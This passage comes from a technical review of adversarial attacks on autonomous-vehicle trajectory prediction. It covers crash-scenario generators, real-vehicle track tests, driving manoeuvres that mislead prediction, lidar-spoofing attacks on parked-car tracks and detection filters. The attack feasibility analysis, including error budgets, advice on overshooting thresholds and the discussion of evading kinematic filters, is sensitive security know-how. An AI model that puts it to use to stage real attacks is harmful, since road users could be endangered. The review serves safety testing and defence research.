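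The expert's results are then used to retrain the generator, a neural network that proposes 32 paths for the attacking vehicle in each scene. Direct preference optimisation trains the network on pairs of paths, making it more likely to produce the solvable path in each pair. Retraining cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The paths stayed about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 s.

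These percentages match a total of 32 paths for each of the study's 480 recorded scenes, so they probably include scenes that Mei and colleagues used for the retraining. Only about 4% of the paths were unsolvable to begin with. The share may be higher among the paths picked for training, which are the most dangerous in each scene.

The expert's foresight makes this test lenient. In the cut-in example, an expert that looked far enough ahead would brake before the swerve began and avoid the crash. AlignADV would then count the scene as solvable, even though a driver who had to see the swerve first would crash.

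The filter's benefit is also unclear. Software trained on solvable paths crashed in 14.79% of normal scenes, compared with 15.95% for software trained on ordinary generated paths, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. When Mei and colleagues also chose scenes to match the software's current weaknesses, the rate fell to 11.80%, so choosing scenes seems to have helped more than the filter.

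### Scoring avoidability while the scene unfolds

Replaying a finished crash with another driver is simple, but it doesn't steer the generator away from scenes that no car could escape as it builds them. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes a score at every moment as it searches for scenes that a car could physically escape but that the tested driver fails.

The score compares the gap between the two vehicles with the distance they would need if they braked at their limits, both along the road and across it. It gives credit for how far the vehicles could move apart in the other direction before impact. If r is the missing distance as a share of the needed distance, the score is

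σ = 1 − √(r_along² + r_across²)

A negative σ means no braking or steering can prevent the crash. Ruan and colleagues call such a moment "physically invalid", although the attacking vehicle's motion may be ordinary. The printed formula can't be exactly what their code computes. It gives a negative score for any car straight ahead in the same lane, no matter how far away, because the two cars already overlap sideways.

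The formula assumes that the ego vehicle reacts instantly but brakes at no more than 3 m/s², about a third of what a dry road allows. The first assumption shortens the calculated stopping distance, and the second lengthens it. From 15 m/s, the formula gives 37.5 m, while a driver who reacts after 0.75 s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 25 m. Below about 7 m/s, that driver needs more distance than the formula gives.

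While σ stays above a chosen margin, ScenePilot trains the attacking vehicle to raise the ego vehicle's risk of crashing. When σ is below the margin or about to be, the training favours moves that raise σ again. The crash rate during training was 37.6% with margins below 0.1 and 7.0% with margins between 0.3 and 0.35. There were no crashes at a margin of 0.35, so the method finds its failures close to the point where escape becomes impossible.

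On a standard set of eight traffic situations, ScenePilot's scenes caused a crash in 89.3% of runs. Scenes from ChatScene, a 2024 generator that writes scenes as code, reached 83.1%, and AdvSim's reached 58.6%. But the tested drivers received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the speed, the rate of turning, and whether a vehicle was in front. They therefore couldn't detect a car coming from the side. Ruan and colleagues also kept only the ten most dangerous of 3,000 training runs on each route.

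Crash rates were much lower with better driving software. In left turns across oncoming traffic, ScenePilot's scenes made the autopilot built into the CARLA simulator crash in 11% of cases, and two learned planners in 15% and 16%. A tester of a commercial system should probably expect rates closer to these. The scenes are still useful for training. Retraining one of the simple drivers on them cut its crash rate on unseen routes from 85.4% to 7.2%, while retraining on ChatScene's scenes cut it to 13.4%.

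Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, replace the formula with a neural network trained on 300,000 simulated interactions. For any state s of the two vehicles, the network estimates

V(s) = the smallest value, over all ways of driving the ego vehicle, of the largest future h

where h is −1 while the vehicles are more than 0.3 m apart and 16 when they are closer. If V is zero or less, some way of driving avoids the crash. SaFeR heavily penalises any move by the attacking vehicle that would make V positive. Otherwise it picks the permitted move that brings the vehicles closest together.

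Cui and colleagues ran the finished scenes twice. In scenes from Waymo's data, the ego vehicle crashed in 76.1% when it replayed its recorded path, while a reactive planner solved 86.5%. Without the penalty, the crash rate was 82.7% and the solution rate only 52.7%, so the penalty removed many scenes the planner couldn't solve while lowering the crash rate only slightly. When the planner solves a scene, it shows that the crash was avoidable, but its failure doesn't show that a crash was unavoidable, since a better planner might have prevented it. Cui and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the unsolved crashes "theoretically unavoidable".

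### Does human-like motion guarantee a drivable path?

SaFeR, CARS and AlignADV all start from models of recorded traffic, and a path that resembles human driving is plausibly one a car can drive. CARS offers the best evidence on this, because Xiao and colleagues measured how often the attacking vehicle exceeded the limits they set on acceleration, braking, lateral acceleration and jerk. They ran the competing generators themselves and smoothed all the paths before measuring.

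| Generator | Time steps that broke a limit | Crashes the reference driver avoided | Of these, crashes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 0.04% | 362 | 352 |
| CARS with a simpler output | 27.40% | 28 | 7 |
| SafeSim | 12.94% | 13 | 0 |
| STRIVE | 36.39% | 30 | 3 |
| Bezier-CAT | 73.08% | 121 | 0 |

Learning from human driving doesn't guarantee a drivable path. STRIVE, published in 2022, also generates crashes with a model learned from traffic, but more than a third of its time steps broke a limit. The two versions of CARS differ only in how they describe the next action. The full version uses a mixture of eight bell curves, and the simpler one uses a single curve, which raised the violation rate from 0.04% to 27.40%. A single curve has to average over distinct options, such as braking and turning, which may be why it does worse.

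The violation rates overstate how many paths are impossible. On STRIVE's paths, acceleration along the road mostly stayed within its limit and lateral acceleration was only slightly over, but jerk often reached three times its limit. The jerk and lateral limits come from regulations, and dry tyres can hold about three times the permitted lateral acceleration, so many of STRIVE's paths may be rough but possible. Bezier-CAT, a rule-based generator, draws a curve into the ego vehicle's path. Its paths are not possible, since their peak acceleration averaged 28.9 m/s², about three times gravity.

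Excluding every crash with any violation of the limits left 97% of CARS's avoidable crashes, with almost the same mix of easy and hard cases. The limits don't include curvature, and the simple motion model in CARS can turn a vehicle on the spot, so a path with an impossibly tight turn could pass the check. This is unlikely unless the vehicle is almost stationary, because the attacking vehicles in CARS turned slowly.

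A model of human driving can produce impossible motion for several reasons. The recordings it learns from contain impossible motion because of tracking errors. Training the model to cause crashes also pushes it away from the ordinary driving it learned. And the model only makes strange motion unlikely, so it doesn't rule out motion beyond a car's physical limits.

SaFeR shows why this difference matters. At each step, its network ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate by how likely a human driver would be to choose them. The attacking vehicle may use only the top 20, and a bicycle model turns its choice into motion. But the combinations include turning rates of up to 1.5 radians per second, which at 10 m/s would require a lateral acceleration of 15 m/s². Only the ranking keeps the vehicle from making such a turn. Cui and colleagues report that the distributions of speed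 and acceleration stay fairly close to those in the recordings, but a few physically impossible moments would hardly change a distribution. They don't report how often a path exceeded a physical limit.

Staying close to human driving also excludes paths that a car could easily drive. SaFeR's crash rate was 20.3% with only the 10 most likely combinations and 76.1% with the top 20. With the top 50 it rose only to 79.4%, while the measured difference from recorded speeds tripled. Few recorded drivers make an emergency stop or a sudden swerve, so a generator limited to likely motion will rarely produce these maneuvers, although an attacker has no reason to avoid them.

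### Combining learned motion with hard limits

An explicit vehicle model gives a firmer guarantee that a real vehicle could drive the path. AdvSim checks every path before the search can use it, so the search can't exceed the model's limits. A path within those limits may still not be sensible driving. In one AdvSim scene, the ego vehicle has to get past a bus that is reversing in the road. A real bus could do this, but most testers wouldn't call it typical traffic.

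Learned generators do better at this, and they can respond as the scene develops. AdvSim fixes the attacking vehicle's whole path before the ego vehicle plans, so the attacker can easily miss an ego vehicle that slows down early. CARS reassesses at every step which nearby vehicle poses the greatest threat, and in 12% to 16% of runs it switches to a different attacking vehicle partway through.

The two approaches are compatible. A generator like SaFeR could remove every combination outside the friction circle before ranking the rest, since speed multiplied by turning rate gives the lateral acceleration. It would also need to limit curvature at low speeds and how fast the steering can change between steps. These tests take almost no compute, and they would guarantee drivable trajectories under the vehicle model rather than just favoring them. The CARS results suggest that a good generator would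 lose few crashes this way, since only 10 of its 362 avoidable crashes contained any violation.

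## Reproducing scenarios with real vehicles

A car that can drive a path within its limits on acceleration, steering and grip may still fail to reproduce an attack. It also has to follow the path closely, reach each point at the right time relative to a moving ego vehicle, and appear in the ego vehicle's sensor data where the attacker intended. Researchers have tested parts of this with full-size self-driving cars on closed tracks, but they used a pedestrian dummy or virtual traffic instead of a real attacking vehicle. A search found no published prediction attack in which a real car drove the adversarial trajectory.

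### Timing

Attacks computed on recorded data assume that the prediction model samples the attacking vehicle's position at exactly the times listed in the path. On the road, the attacker can't know when the model will sample. Suppose the model samples every half second, and the vehicle swings from one side to the other in that time, so that it is at the edge of its swing at every sample. If the samples come a quarter of a second later, the vehicle is crossing the centre at each one, and the model receives a straight path.

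The same delay changes the readings less when the vehicle weaves more slowly. If the vehicle swings half a metre to either side and takes three seconds to go across and back, each reading changes by at most 26 cm. Apollo's prediction network reads ten positions a second, so the timing is never off by more than 0.05 s, which changes a reading by about 5 cm.

The attacking vehicle must also be in the right place relative to the ego vehicle. At 10 m/s, starting 0.2 s late leaves it 2 m behind its planned position. The forecast may hardly change, since it depends mostly on the attacking vehicle's own motion. But the delay changes where the falsely predicted lane change would cross the ego vehicle's path, and therefore whether and how hard the ego vehicle brakes.

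### A hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum Station

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how often failures found in simulation recur on a track. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and built a copy of it in the LGSVL simulator. In both places, a car running Apollo 3.5 turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, stopped partway and then walked on. The researchers varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. (The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre.)

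About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat with a real Lincoln MKZ and a jointed pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation. Three had been safe, but a small change in the pedestrian's behaviour would have made them unsafe. The other two had been safe and would have stayed safe after small changes.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
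|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 |

The simulated failures recurred in five of eight runs (62.5%), and in one of these the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs that should have been safe, 14 were. If the six unsafe runs had fallen at random among the 23, the chance of five or more being in the two failure cases would have been less than 1%, so the simulation did help to find real failures. The recurrence rate is much less certain. The eight runs came from only two cases, and even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 24% to 91%.

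A failure on the track may also have a different cause from the one in simulation. Fremont and colleagues replayed the track recordings to diagnose each unsafe run. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, where the car came 6 cm closer than the safe distance, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other three recurrences, the planner seems to have been at fault, typically by switching between yielding and going first. They give no matching diagnosis for the simulated runs, so the five recurrences don't show that the same fault occurred in simulation and on the track.

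Timing was a weak point of the set-up. The platform couldn't start the dummy automatically at a chosen distance or after a chosen delay, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. Triggering it half a second late would misplace the dummy, which walked at 1 m/s, by half a metre, but the same delay would misplace a car travelling at 10 m/s by 5 m. The researchers also skipped some simulated failures with long starting delays because the equipment made them hard to stage.

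To separate staging errors from simulator errors, they took the dummy's actual timing from several track runs and simulated each run five more times with it. In the four runs with accurate position logs, the car's real and simulated paths still differed by about a metre on average, even after similar points on the two paths were matched up. Repeated simulations of the same run differed by 0.2 to 0.4 m. The one-metre difference matters to an attacker who uses a simulator to predict where the ego vehicle will be, because most attacks allow a shift of at most a metre.

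The marginal cases suggest how an attacker might cope with such errors. Of the 15 runs that should have been safe, only one was unsafe. Its scenario had a comfortable 5.85 m margin in simulation, but similar scenarios failed. An attacker could therefore choose a path that still works when its timing or shape changes slightly, even if another path causes a larger error when driven perfectly.

### Real cars in virtual traffic

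Staging near-crashes with real vehicles is dangerous, so Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, tested a real car in entirely virtual traffic. The car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, drove on a 4 km motorway track at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban test track at Mcity, a University of Michigan site. A traffic simulator tracked the car's position and moved virtual vehicles around it, and Autoware responded to them as if they were on the track.

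The virtual vehicles mostly drove like ordinary traffic, but a neural network controlled when one of them made a dangerous move, such as cutting in. To estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic, the researchers weighted each crash down in proportion to how much rarer the moves leading to it would be there than in the tests. For example, if a cut-in normally happens once in 100,000 opportunities and the network triggers it once in ten, a resulting crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimate reached the chosen precision, about 30% either way, after 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 at Mcity. Reaching that precision in ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests at each site.

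Virtual vehicles can therefore make a real car fail within a practical number of tests. But the main results are overall crash rates and, unlike the GoMentum results, they don't show how often a particular simulated crash recurs on the track.

Some of the virtual vehicles' moves may also be impossible for a real car. Every tenth of a second, a virtual vehicle can choose an acceleration between −4 and 2 m/s², which any car can manage, or a lane change that takes one second. To move 3.7 m sideways in one second, starting and ending parallel to the lane, a car needs a lateral acceleration of at least

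4 × 3.7 / 1² = 14.8 m/s²

The one-second lane change used in training needs about one and a half times the grip that tyres have on a dry road. Even at the limit of grip, a car needs at least 1.2 s to change lanes. Feng and colleagues note that their method would also work with more realistic manoeuvres. If the track tests also used the one-second lane change, some of the crashes may have depended on a cut-in that no attacking vehicle could make.

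Mixed testing also doesn't check whether the ego vehicle would perceive the attacker's motion as intended. A virtual vehicle reflects no laser light, so the simulator has to supply its position. A real attacking vehicle can disappear behind another car, or the ego vehicle's tracker can lose it for a moment, and either could interrupt the pattern the attacker is trying to show.

Tests with real vehicles are fairly common, but few concern prediction. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. Of these, 76 used full-size vehicles and 21 used mixed reality to narrow the gap. Only two tested a system that predicts trajectories or motion. The reviewers call for paired simulated and physical runs, with separate counts of failures that occur only in simulation and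 those that occur only in reality. Both kinds occurred at GoMentum, where three of the eight runs expected to fail were safe and one of the 15 expected to be safe failed.

Some of the newest test systems use small vehicles. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine mobile robots with a realistic simulator. *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a system that combines miniature vehicles with virtual ones and lets people drive either kind.

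Small vehicles are cheap and safe to crash, but they are a poor test of whether a full-size car could drive a path. If a full-size car zigzags 10 cm to either side, changing sides every tenth of a second, it needs at least 80 m/s² of lateral acceleration. A tenth-scale model following a scaled-down path with the same timing moves only 1 cm to either side and needs 8 m/s². Good tyres on a dry surface can provide that, so the model could drive a path that is impossible for the full-size car.

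### Acero's simulated manoeuvres

*Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a practical plan for attacking a car by driving near it. Its system, Acero, searches for throttle, brake and steering commands for an attacking vehicle that make the ego vehicle break a safety rule, such as staying in its lane. The attacking vehicle must not crash or break certain traffic laws, and it can use at most 60% of full throttle, braking or steering. Acero succeeded in 341 of 7,000 attempts against Autoware and openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The researchers grouped the successes into 28 kinds of manoeuvre. They ran every attack in the CARLA simulator and tested none with real vehicles.

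In one attack, a police car is parked ahead of the ego vehicle. The attacking vehicle starts to cut in, steers back, brakes and then passes the police car. Autoware predicts that the attacking vehicle will turn right, then mistakenly applies this prediction to the police car. It therefore predicts that the parked car will move out of the way, and the ego vehicle drives into it.

To test whether a human driver could repeat the manoeuvres, Song and colleagues replayed one attack of each kind ten times, changing every command at random by up to 5%. The attacks still worked in 25% of the replays against openpilot and 27% against Autoware. They conclude that a human driver could carry out the attacks. This success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

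However, the 5% is an assumption about human drivers, and random errors partly cancel out, while constant errors add up. A driver who should brake at 4 m/s² but always brakes 5% too gently will be 40 cm too far forward after two seconds. The published results also don't include a success rate for exact replays in the original conditions, so it's unclear how many of the failures came from the altered commands. The attacks were also sensitive to weather. When replayed with the same commands in 14 types of weather, they worked in only 37% of cases against openpilot and 23% against Autoware.

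A driver may find it easier to get into position than to follow the commands. In one set of cut-in attacks, about 70% of the successes started with the attacking vehicle 12 to 17 m from the ego vehicle. If the gap is closing at 3 m/s, the driver has 1.7 s to begin within that range. But a good starting position was far from sufficient, since only 42 of the 500 attempts succeeded.

Attacks that block the ego vehicle's view probably tolerate the most error, because the attacking vehicle only has to be in the way. These made up 13 of the 28 kinds of attack, but they don't target prediction. Another ten exploited perception errors, which the researchers take to include losing track of an object and mispredicting its path.

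Song and colleagues say they stayed in simulation for safety and argue that modern simulators are accurate enough. The GoMentum results make that doubtful for manoeuvres that depend on small differences in position. The simulated ego vehicles also had no automatic emergency braking, which might have prevented some of the crashes. In a follow-up, *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries* (2025), Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues warn that people around the world could copy a published manoeuvre. They also worked in simulation and list controlled tests on real vehicles as future work.

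Song and colleagues cite an anecdote from the road, a 2020 video in which a car passes a Tesla on Autopilot and the Tesla steers off the road until its driver intervenes. They describe the other driver as aggressive or inconsiderate, but not obviously malicious. The incident shows that driving nearby can disturb an automated car, but nobody had computed the manoeuvre, and a prediction error may not have been the cause.

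### How much error an attack could survive

An attacker can measure their own position very accurately. The car at GoMentum had a satellite receiver that used correction signals to locate it to about 2 cm. Steering robots for track tests can typically follow a path to within a few centimetres. An ordinary driver wanders by about 20 cm within the lane, though much of this is slow drift, which moves the whole path sideways without changing its shape much.

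The ego vehicle adds an error of its own when it measures where the attacking vehicle is. The attacker can't reduce this error. Its size depends on the sensors, the distance and the tracking software, but suppose it is 10 cm. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With 2 cm from the receiver and 5 cm from the robot, the total is

√(2² + 5² + 10²) ≈ 11 cm

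For a human driver who is off by 20 cm, the total is about 22 cm. The table compares several published perturbations with these two totals.

| Attack | Shift in the observed path | Multiple of an 11 cm error (robot) | Multiple of a 22 cm error (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumann and colleagues, hiding a collision | at most 0.07 m on average | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Schumann and colleagues, future constrained | 0.15 m, average largest shift | 1.3 | 0.7 |
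| Zhang and colleagues, small shifts | up to 0.2 m | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, fake lane change | up to 0.5 m | 4 | 2 |
| SA-Attack, search before repair | up to 1 m | 9 | 4 |

Shifts under about 20 cm would be hard to reproduce reliably, even with a robot. Half a metre seems feasible for a robot, and perhaps for a skilled driver who can try several times. These distances are only a rough guide, because an attack's size doesn't determine how precisely the attacker has to drive. Hiding a collision, for example, needs almost no precision in the observed path, since the attacker can approach normally and then pull out.

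Errors in speed and direction matter more than errors in position, because the forecast extends them into the future. If the ego vehicle measures two positions half a second apart, each with an independent sideways error of 5 cm, the estimated sideways speed is off by about 14 cm/s. A forecast that continued at that speed would be about 85 cm off after six seconds, even without an attack. Real models use more positions and learn to discount noise, but measurement errors can still weaken an attack or occasionally strengthen it.

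Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on how much noise an attack can tolerate. The targeted attack from Tan and colleagues still worked with random errors of up to 10 cm for a car at 10 m/s. In the 2026 smoothing study, 25 cm of noise removed most of one attack's effect, but that study averaged many noisy forecasts. Individual forecasts could still have been badly wrong, so the result doesn't show that every attack would fail at that level of noise.

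The shape of the path probably matters as much as its size. Smoothing every trajectory weakened the attack by Zhang and colleagues only slightly, so an attack doesn't seem to need the rapid wiggles that a car would struggle to reproduce. The attack that hides a real lane change looks especially practical because its path is already smooth.

By contrast, the attack from Li and colleagues stops just past its threshold, so a small driving error could bring the forecast back below it. An attacker using a real car would do better to aim well past the threshold.

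### What a track test would take

The published physical attack on trajectory prediction uses objects placed to deceive the ego vehicle's lidar, not the way another car drives. Safety is a good reason to avoid staging crashes between real cars, but a weaker reason to avoid testing a fake lane change. In that test, the attacking vehicle stays in its own lane throughout, and a false prediction should only make the ego vehicle brake, which is a manageable risk on a closed track with nobody behind it.

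Such a test would need as many control runs on the unaltered path as runs on the adversarial one, because driving errors and sensor noise alone could cause false forecasts. Researchers would also need to log what the ego vehicle perceived and predicted, so that they could trace a failed attack to the driving, the tracking or the model. If the ego vehicle falsely predicted a lane change in 8 of 15 adversarial runs and 1 of 15 control runs, chance alone would produce a difference that large in the expected direction less than 1% of the time. At GoMentum, eight people needed half a day to set up their equipment and another half day for about 25 runs, so 30 runs might take little more than a day once the software was ready.

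Testing an attack that hides a cut-in or a collision would be harder, because the cars might hit each other. Track operators use inflatable cars for such tests, but the platform that moves one has its own limits on speed, acceleration and turning. Researchers would have to check the path against those limits as well as a real car's. If the platform couldn't follow the path, they would be testing a gentler manoeuvre than the one a real attacker could drive.

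## Misleading the prediction through the sensors instead

An attacker can also mislead the prediction model without driving. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) disturb the ego vehicle's measurements of a parked car. The prediction model then receives a past trajectory that the car never drove, and that sometimes no car could drive. A car's physical limits don't restrict this attack, but the attacker can induce only certain measurement errors, and only for a limited time.

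### A parked car that seems to pull out

Lou and colleagues object to attacks by driving because a car can hardly follow a computed path exactly and because the path assumes a certain speed for the ego vehicle. Both objections have some merit, since small perturbations require very precise driving and the ego vehicle's speed affects whether a false forecast crosses its path.

In this scenario, the ego vehicle approaches a car parked beside the next lane. The ego vehicle's lidar produces a cloud of points, and a neural network called a detector fits a box around each car to give its position, size and heading. A tracker then links the boxes from successive scans into a trajectory. Ordinary objects near the parked car add points to the cloud, so the detector puts the box slightly out of place or facing the wrong way. The attacker wants the prediction model to forecast that the parked car will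 pull out, which would make the ego vehicle brake or swerve.

The attacker knows the detector, tracker and prediction model, and has driven past beforehand with a lidar to record the scene. They don't need the ego vehicle's live data.

### Working backwards from the forecast

The attacker first searches for a harmful measurement error, then for an arrangement of objects that causes it. This takes far fewer attempts than testing random arrangements on the complete software would.

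Lou and colleagues tested which observations matter most by giving two prediction models five observed states and altering one at a time. Without an attack, the forecast was on average 6.3 m from the ego vehicle's planned path. Altering the oldest state reduced the distance only to 6.1 m for Trajectron++ and 5.9 m for AgentFormer, while altering the newest reduced it to 2.7 m and 3.9 m. AgentFormer measures every position relative to the newest one, so an error there affects the whole history.

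The attack therefore targets the newest observation, made when the ego vehicle reaches a chosen point on the road. The lidar's view from that point is the same at any speed, although the earlier views differ. The attack uses projected gradient descent to search for an error in position and heading that brings the forecast close to the ego vehicle's path, on average across several ego speeds. The error must stay within two standard deviations of the errors that sample arrangements caused. These limits apply to the sensor's mistakes, whereas the 2022 attack took its limits from the motion of real traffic.

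The second stage compares the harmful errors with the measured effects of the sample arrangements, picks the closest matches and refines them. In tests on 100 scenes, objects usually moved the detected position by less than a metre along each axis but sometimes reversed the detected heading.

### Results in recorded scenes and on a real road

Lou and colleagues tested the attack in 100 nuScenes scenes, at 0.5 to 1.5 times the ego vehicle's recorded speed. With 2,000 queries to the driving software, up to 63% of forecasts crossed the ego vehicle's planned path. They call this the collision rate, though it counts predicted collisions rather than crashes. The attack did better with 400 queries than a random search did with 2,000. Arrangements computed for Trajectron++ also worked on AgentFormer, though the rate peaked at 31%.

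With 100 queries, the attack changed the ego vehicle's plan in more than half of 400 cases, in ways that Lou and colleagues classify as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. They count braking as sudden if the new plan falls 2 m short of the original. If the plan covers three seconds, steady braking at 0.44 m/s² would meet that threshold, and a passenger would hardly notice it. Some of the "hazardous" responses may therefore have been mild.

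In the physical trials, a test car with a lidar drove past a parked Tesla at 5 and 10 km/h. A trial counted as a success if the test car's planned path changed by more than 1 m on average.

| Arrangement of objects | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Computed, parked car on the left | 9 of 10 |
| Computed, parked car on the right | 9 of 10 |
| Random search, parked car on the left | 6 of 10 |
| Random positions, both sides | 0 of 10 |

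The gap between 18 successes in 20 and none in 10 is too large to be chance, so the errors do carry through from a real lidar to the plan. But the 20 trials used one parked car and only two computed arrangements. The researchers also recorded the data on the road and then fed it to the driving software, so the trials measured planned braking. A car can stop from 10 km/h within about half a metre, and the results don't show whether the attack would work at speeds where a sudden stop is dangerous.

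The attack still depends on placing the objects precisely. Moving them by 10 cm reduced the successes from five in five trials to three, and moving them by 30 cm reduced the successes to one. When the ego vehicle drove a metre to one side of the expected line, the attack worked in five of ten trials. But an attacker can position a stationary object to within 10 cm much more easily than a moving car.

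### Making the error last

An attack on one observation has only a brief effect. Once the ego vehicle has passed the chosen point, the false observation moves further back in the history, and the vehicle may resume normal driving. Yu, Han and colleagues added in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that software can easily filter out an error in a single frame (one time step of the history), and they extended the attack to five consecutive frames.

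The method treats each of the five frames in turn as the newest, computes a harmful error for it, and joins the errors into a sequence. Particle swarm optimisation then searches for an arrangement of objects that reproduces the sequence, comparing position, heading and overall shape. The search represents each object as a single point, which makes the result less sensitive to the object's size and orientation.

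Yu and colleagues compared the two methods in 50 nuScenes scenes, using the same driving software as Lou and colleagues. The table gives the share of forecasts that crossed the ego vehicle's planned path.

| Test | Single-frame attack | Five-frame attack |
|---|---|---|
| Newest time step | 42% | 64% |
| Average over four time steps | 26% | 53% |
| Ego vehicle 1 m from the expected point | 12% | 62% |
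| AgentFormer, which the attacker had not used | 28% | 26% |

The five-frame attack lasts longer and depends less on exactly where the ego vehicle is. Its advantage at the newest step is less certain. When Yu and colleagues varied the number of candidates in the particle swarm from 5 to 20, the rate rose from 50% to 64%, fell to 44%, then rose to 68%, so randomness in the search may explain part of the gap. On a model the attacker hadn't used, the longer attack didn't produce a higher collision rate, although it changed the ego vehicle's plan slightly more. Yu and colleagues ran no physical trials.

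Yu and colleagues suggest that filters may struggle to detect their attack because the predicted trajectories look smooth, but they didn't test the attack against a filter. A filter would examine the observed history, which can be jagged even when the prediction is smooth. Their method computes the error for each frame separately, and they describe the resulting states as uncorrelated. If the errors were a metre in alternating directions every half second, the parked car would seem to accelerate at up to 16 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. Spreading the error over more frames could therefore make the attack easier to detect.

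### Actual and perceived motion

The prediction model never receives a vehicle's true trajectory. At each time step t, it receives

perceived positionₜ = true positionₜ + measurement errorₜ

An attacker who drives the car has to choose a trajectory that a real car can follow. Disturbing the sensors removes this limit, because the attacker can change the car's perceived positions without changing its true ones. For example, a parked car's perceived history may include a half-turn on the spot, even though the car never moved.

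An undrivable history therefore rules out an attack only if the attacker has to drive it. But this doesn't show that the attacks with no vehicle limits on their position changes are feasible. Some of them need a different error of a particular size every tenth of a second, and neither lidar study shows that objects can produce such a sequence. Anyone who justifies an undrivable attack by citing sensor errors has to show that a sensor can make them.

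*SoK* describes several other limits. Most self-driving cars combine several sensors, so an attacker may have to deceive more than one. Of 59 attacks on detection or on the car's estimate of its own position, researchers had tested only four against combined sensors. Both lidar attacks on prediction used lidar alone. Injecting false points with a laser is hardest at close range, where a real object returns many points.

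An error also has to last, because many trackers use a Kalman filter, which reduces the effect of a brief fault by combining each new measurement with the position expected from earlier ones. Apollo smooths trajectories before prediction and may make no forecast for an object that is moving too slowly. According to *SoK*, it would make none for a parked car, so the attack from Lou and colleagues, in its present form, would probably fail against Apollo. Apollo also relies on its neural prediction network only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, which limits attacks carried out by driving as well.

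An attacker could also target the ego vehicle's estimate of its own position, which it uses to place other cars on the map. In one case that *SoK* demonstrates on nuScenes data, an error of less than a metre made another vehicle seem about to accelerate towards the ego vehicle. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used lasers to cause much larger position errors, of more than 4.2 m, on real ground vehicles. A constant error would shift a whole trajectory without changing its shape, so faking a manoeuvre requires an error that changes over time.

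### Rejecting impossible histories

Lou and colleagues tested a filter based on the kinematic bicycle model. Between two frames, it allows a heading change of at most

v·Δt·tan δ / L

where v is the speed, δ the largest steering angle and L the wheelbase. They set δ to 1 radian and L to 2.5 m, which permits a turning radius of 1.6 m, less than half of what a family car needs. If at least two heading changes exceed the limit, the filter treats the scene as an attack and replaces the suspicious states with ones that the bicycle model predicts from earlier states.

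The filter detected 178 of 400 attacked scenes (44.5%) and reduced the collision rate from 40% to 25%. Its rule may explain some misses. An error in only the newest frame produces one excessive heading change, because the heading hasn't turned back yet. A false shift in position also raises the apparent speed, which loosens the limit on heading changes. If the box jumps a metre between frames, the formula allows a turn of 36 degrees.

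Stricter limits would probably detect more attacks, but not all. Suppose the errors make a parked car seem to creep forward by a metre over two seconds, accelerating at a constant 0.5 m/s². A car that is really pulling out can produce exactly the same history, so no limit on vehicle motion can reject it. Even with a perfect filter, the attacker would face a version of AdvDO's problem, which is to find a misleading history that a car could drive. Nobody would have to drive it, but the sensor errors would have to follow it closely throughout. Neither lidar study tests an attack designed to pass such a filter.

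An attacker can also leave the filter nothing to check. In another demonstration in *SoK*, the detector mislabeled a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's trajectory and started a new one, which was too short for the prediction model to use.

Checks that compare perceived motion with independent evidence may work better against some attacks. For example, a car's motion sensors give a separate estimate of how far it has moved. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to detect laser attacks on the car's position estimate. But these sensors can't show whether another car has moved. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports detecting over 98% of fake vehicles that appear in a single frame. A real car whose bounding box shifts slightly is harder to catch, because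 the car is present in every frame.

PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's motion fits its type, flagged 4 (1%) of the 400 scenes that Lou and colleagues attacked. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on camera-guided drones, cites a false-alarm rate of 5% for PercepGuard on ordinary input. If that rate applied here, PercepGuard would flag attacked scenes less often than ordinary ones, so an alarm would be no evidence of an attack.

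### When honest tracks look impossible

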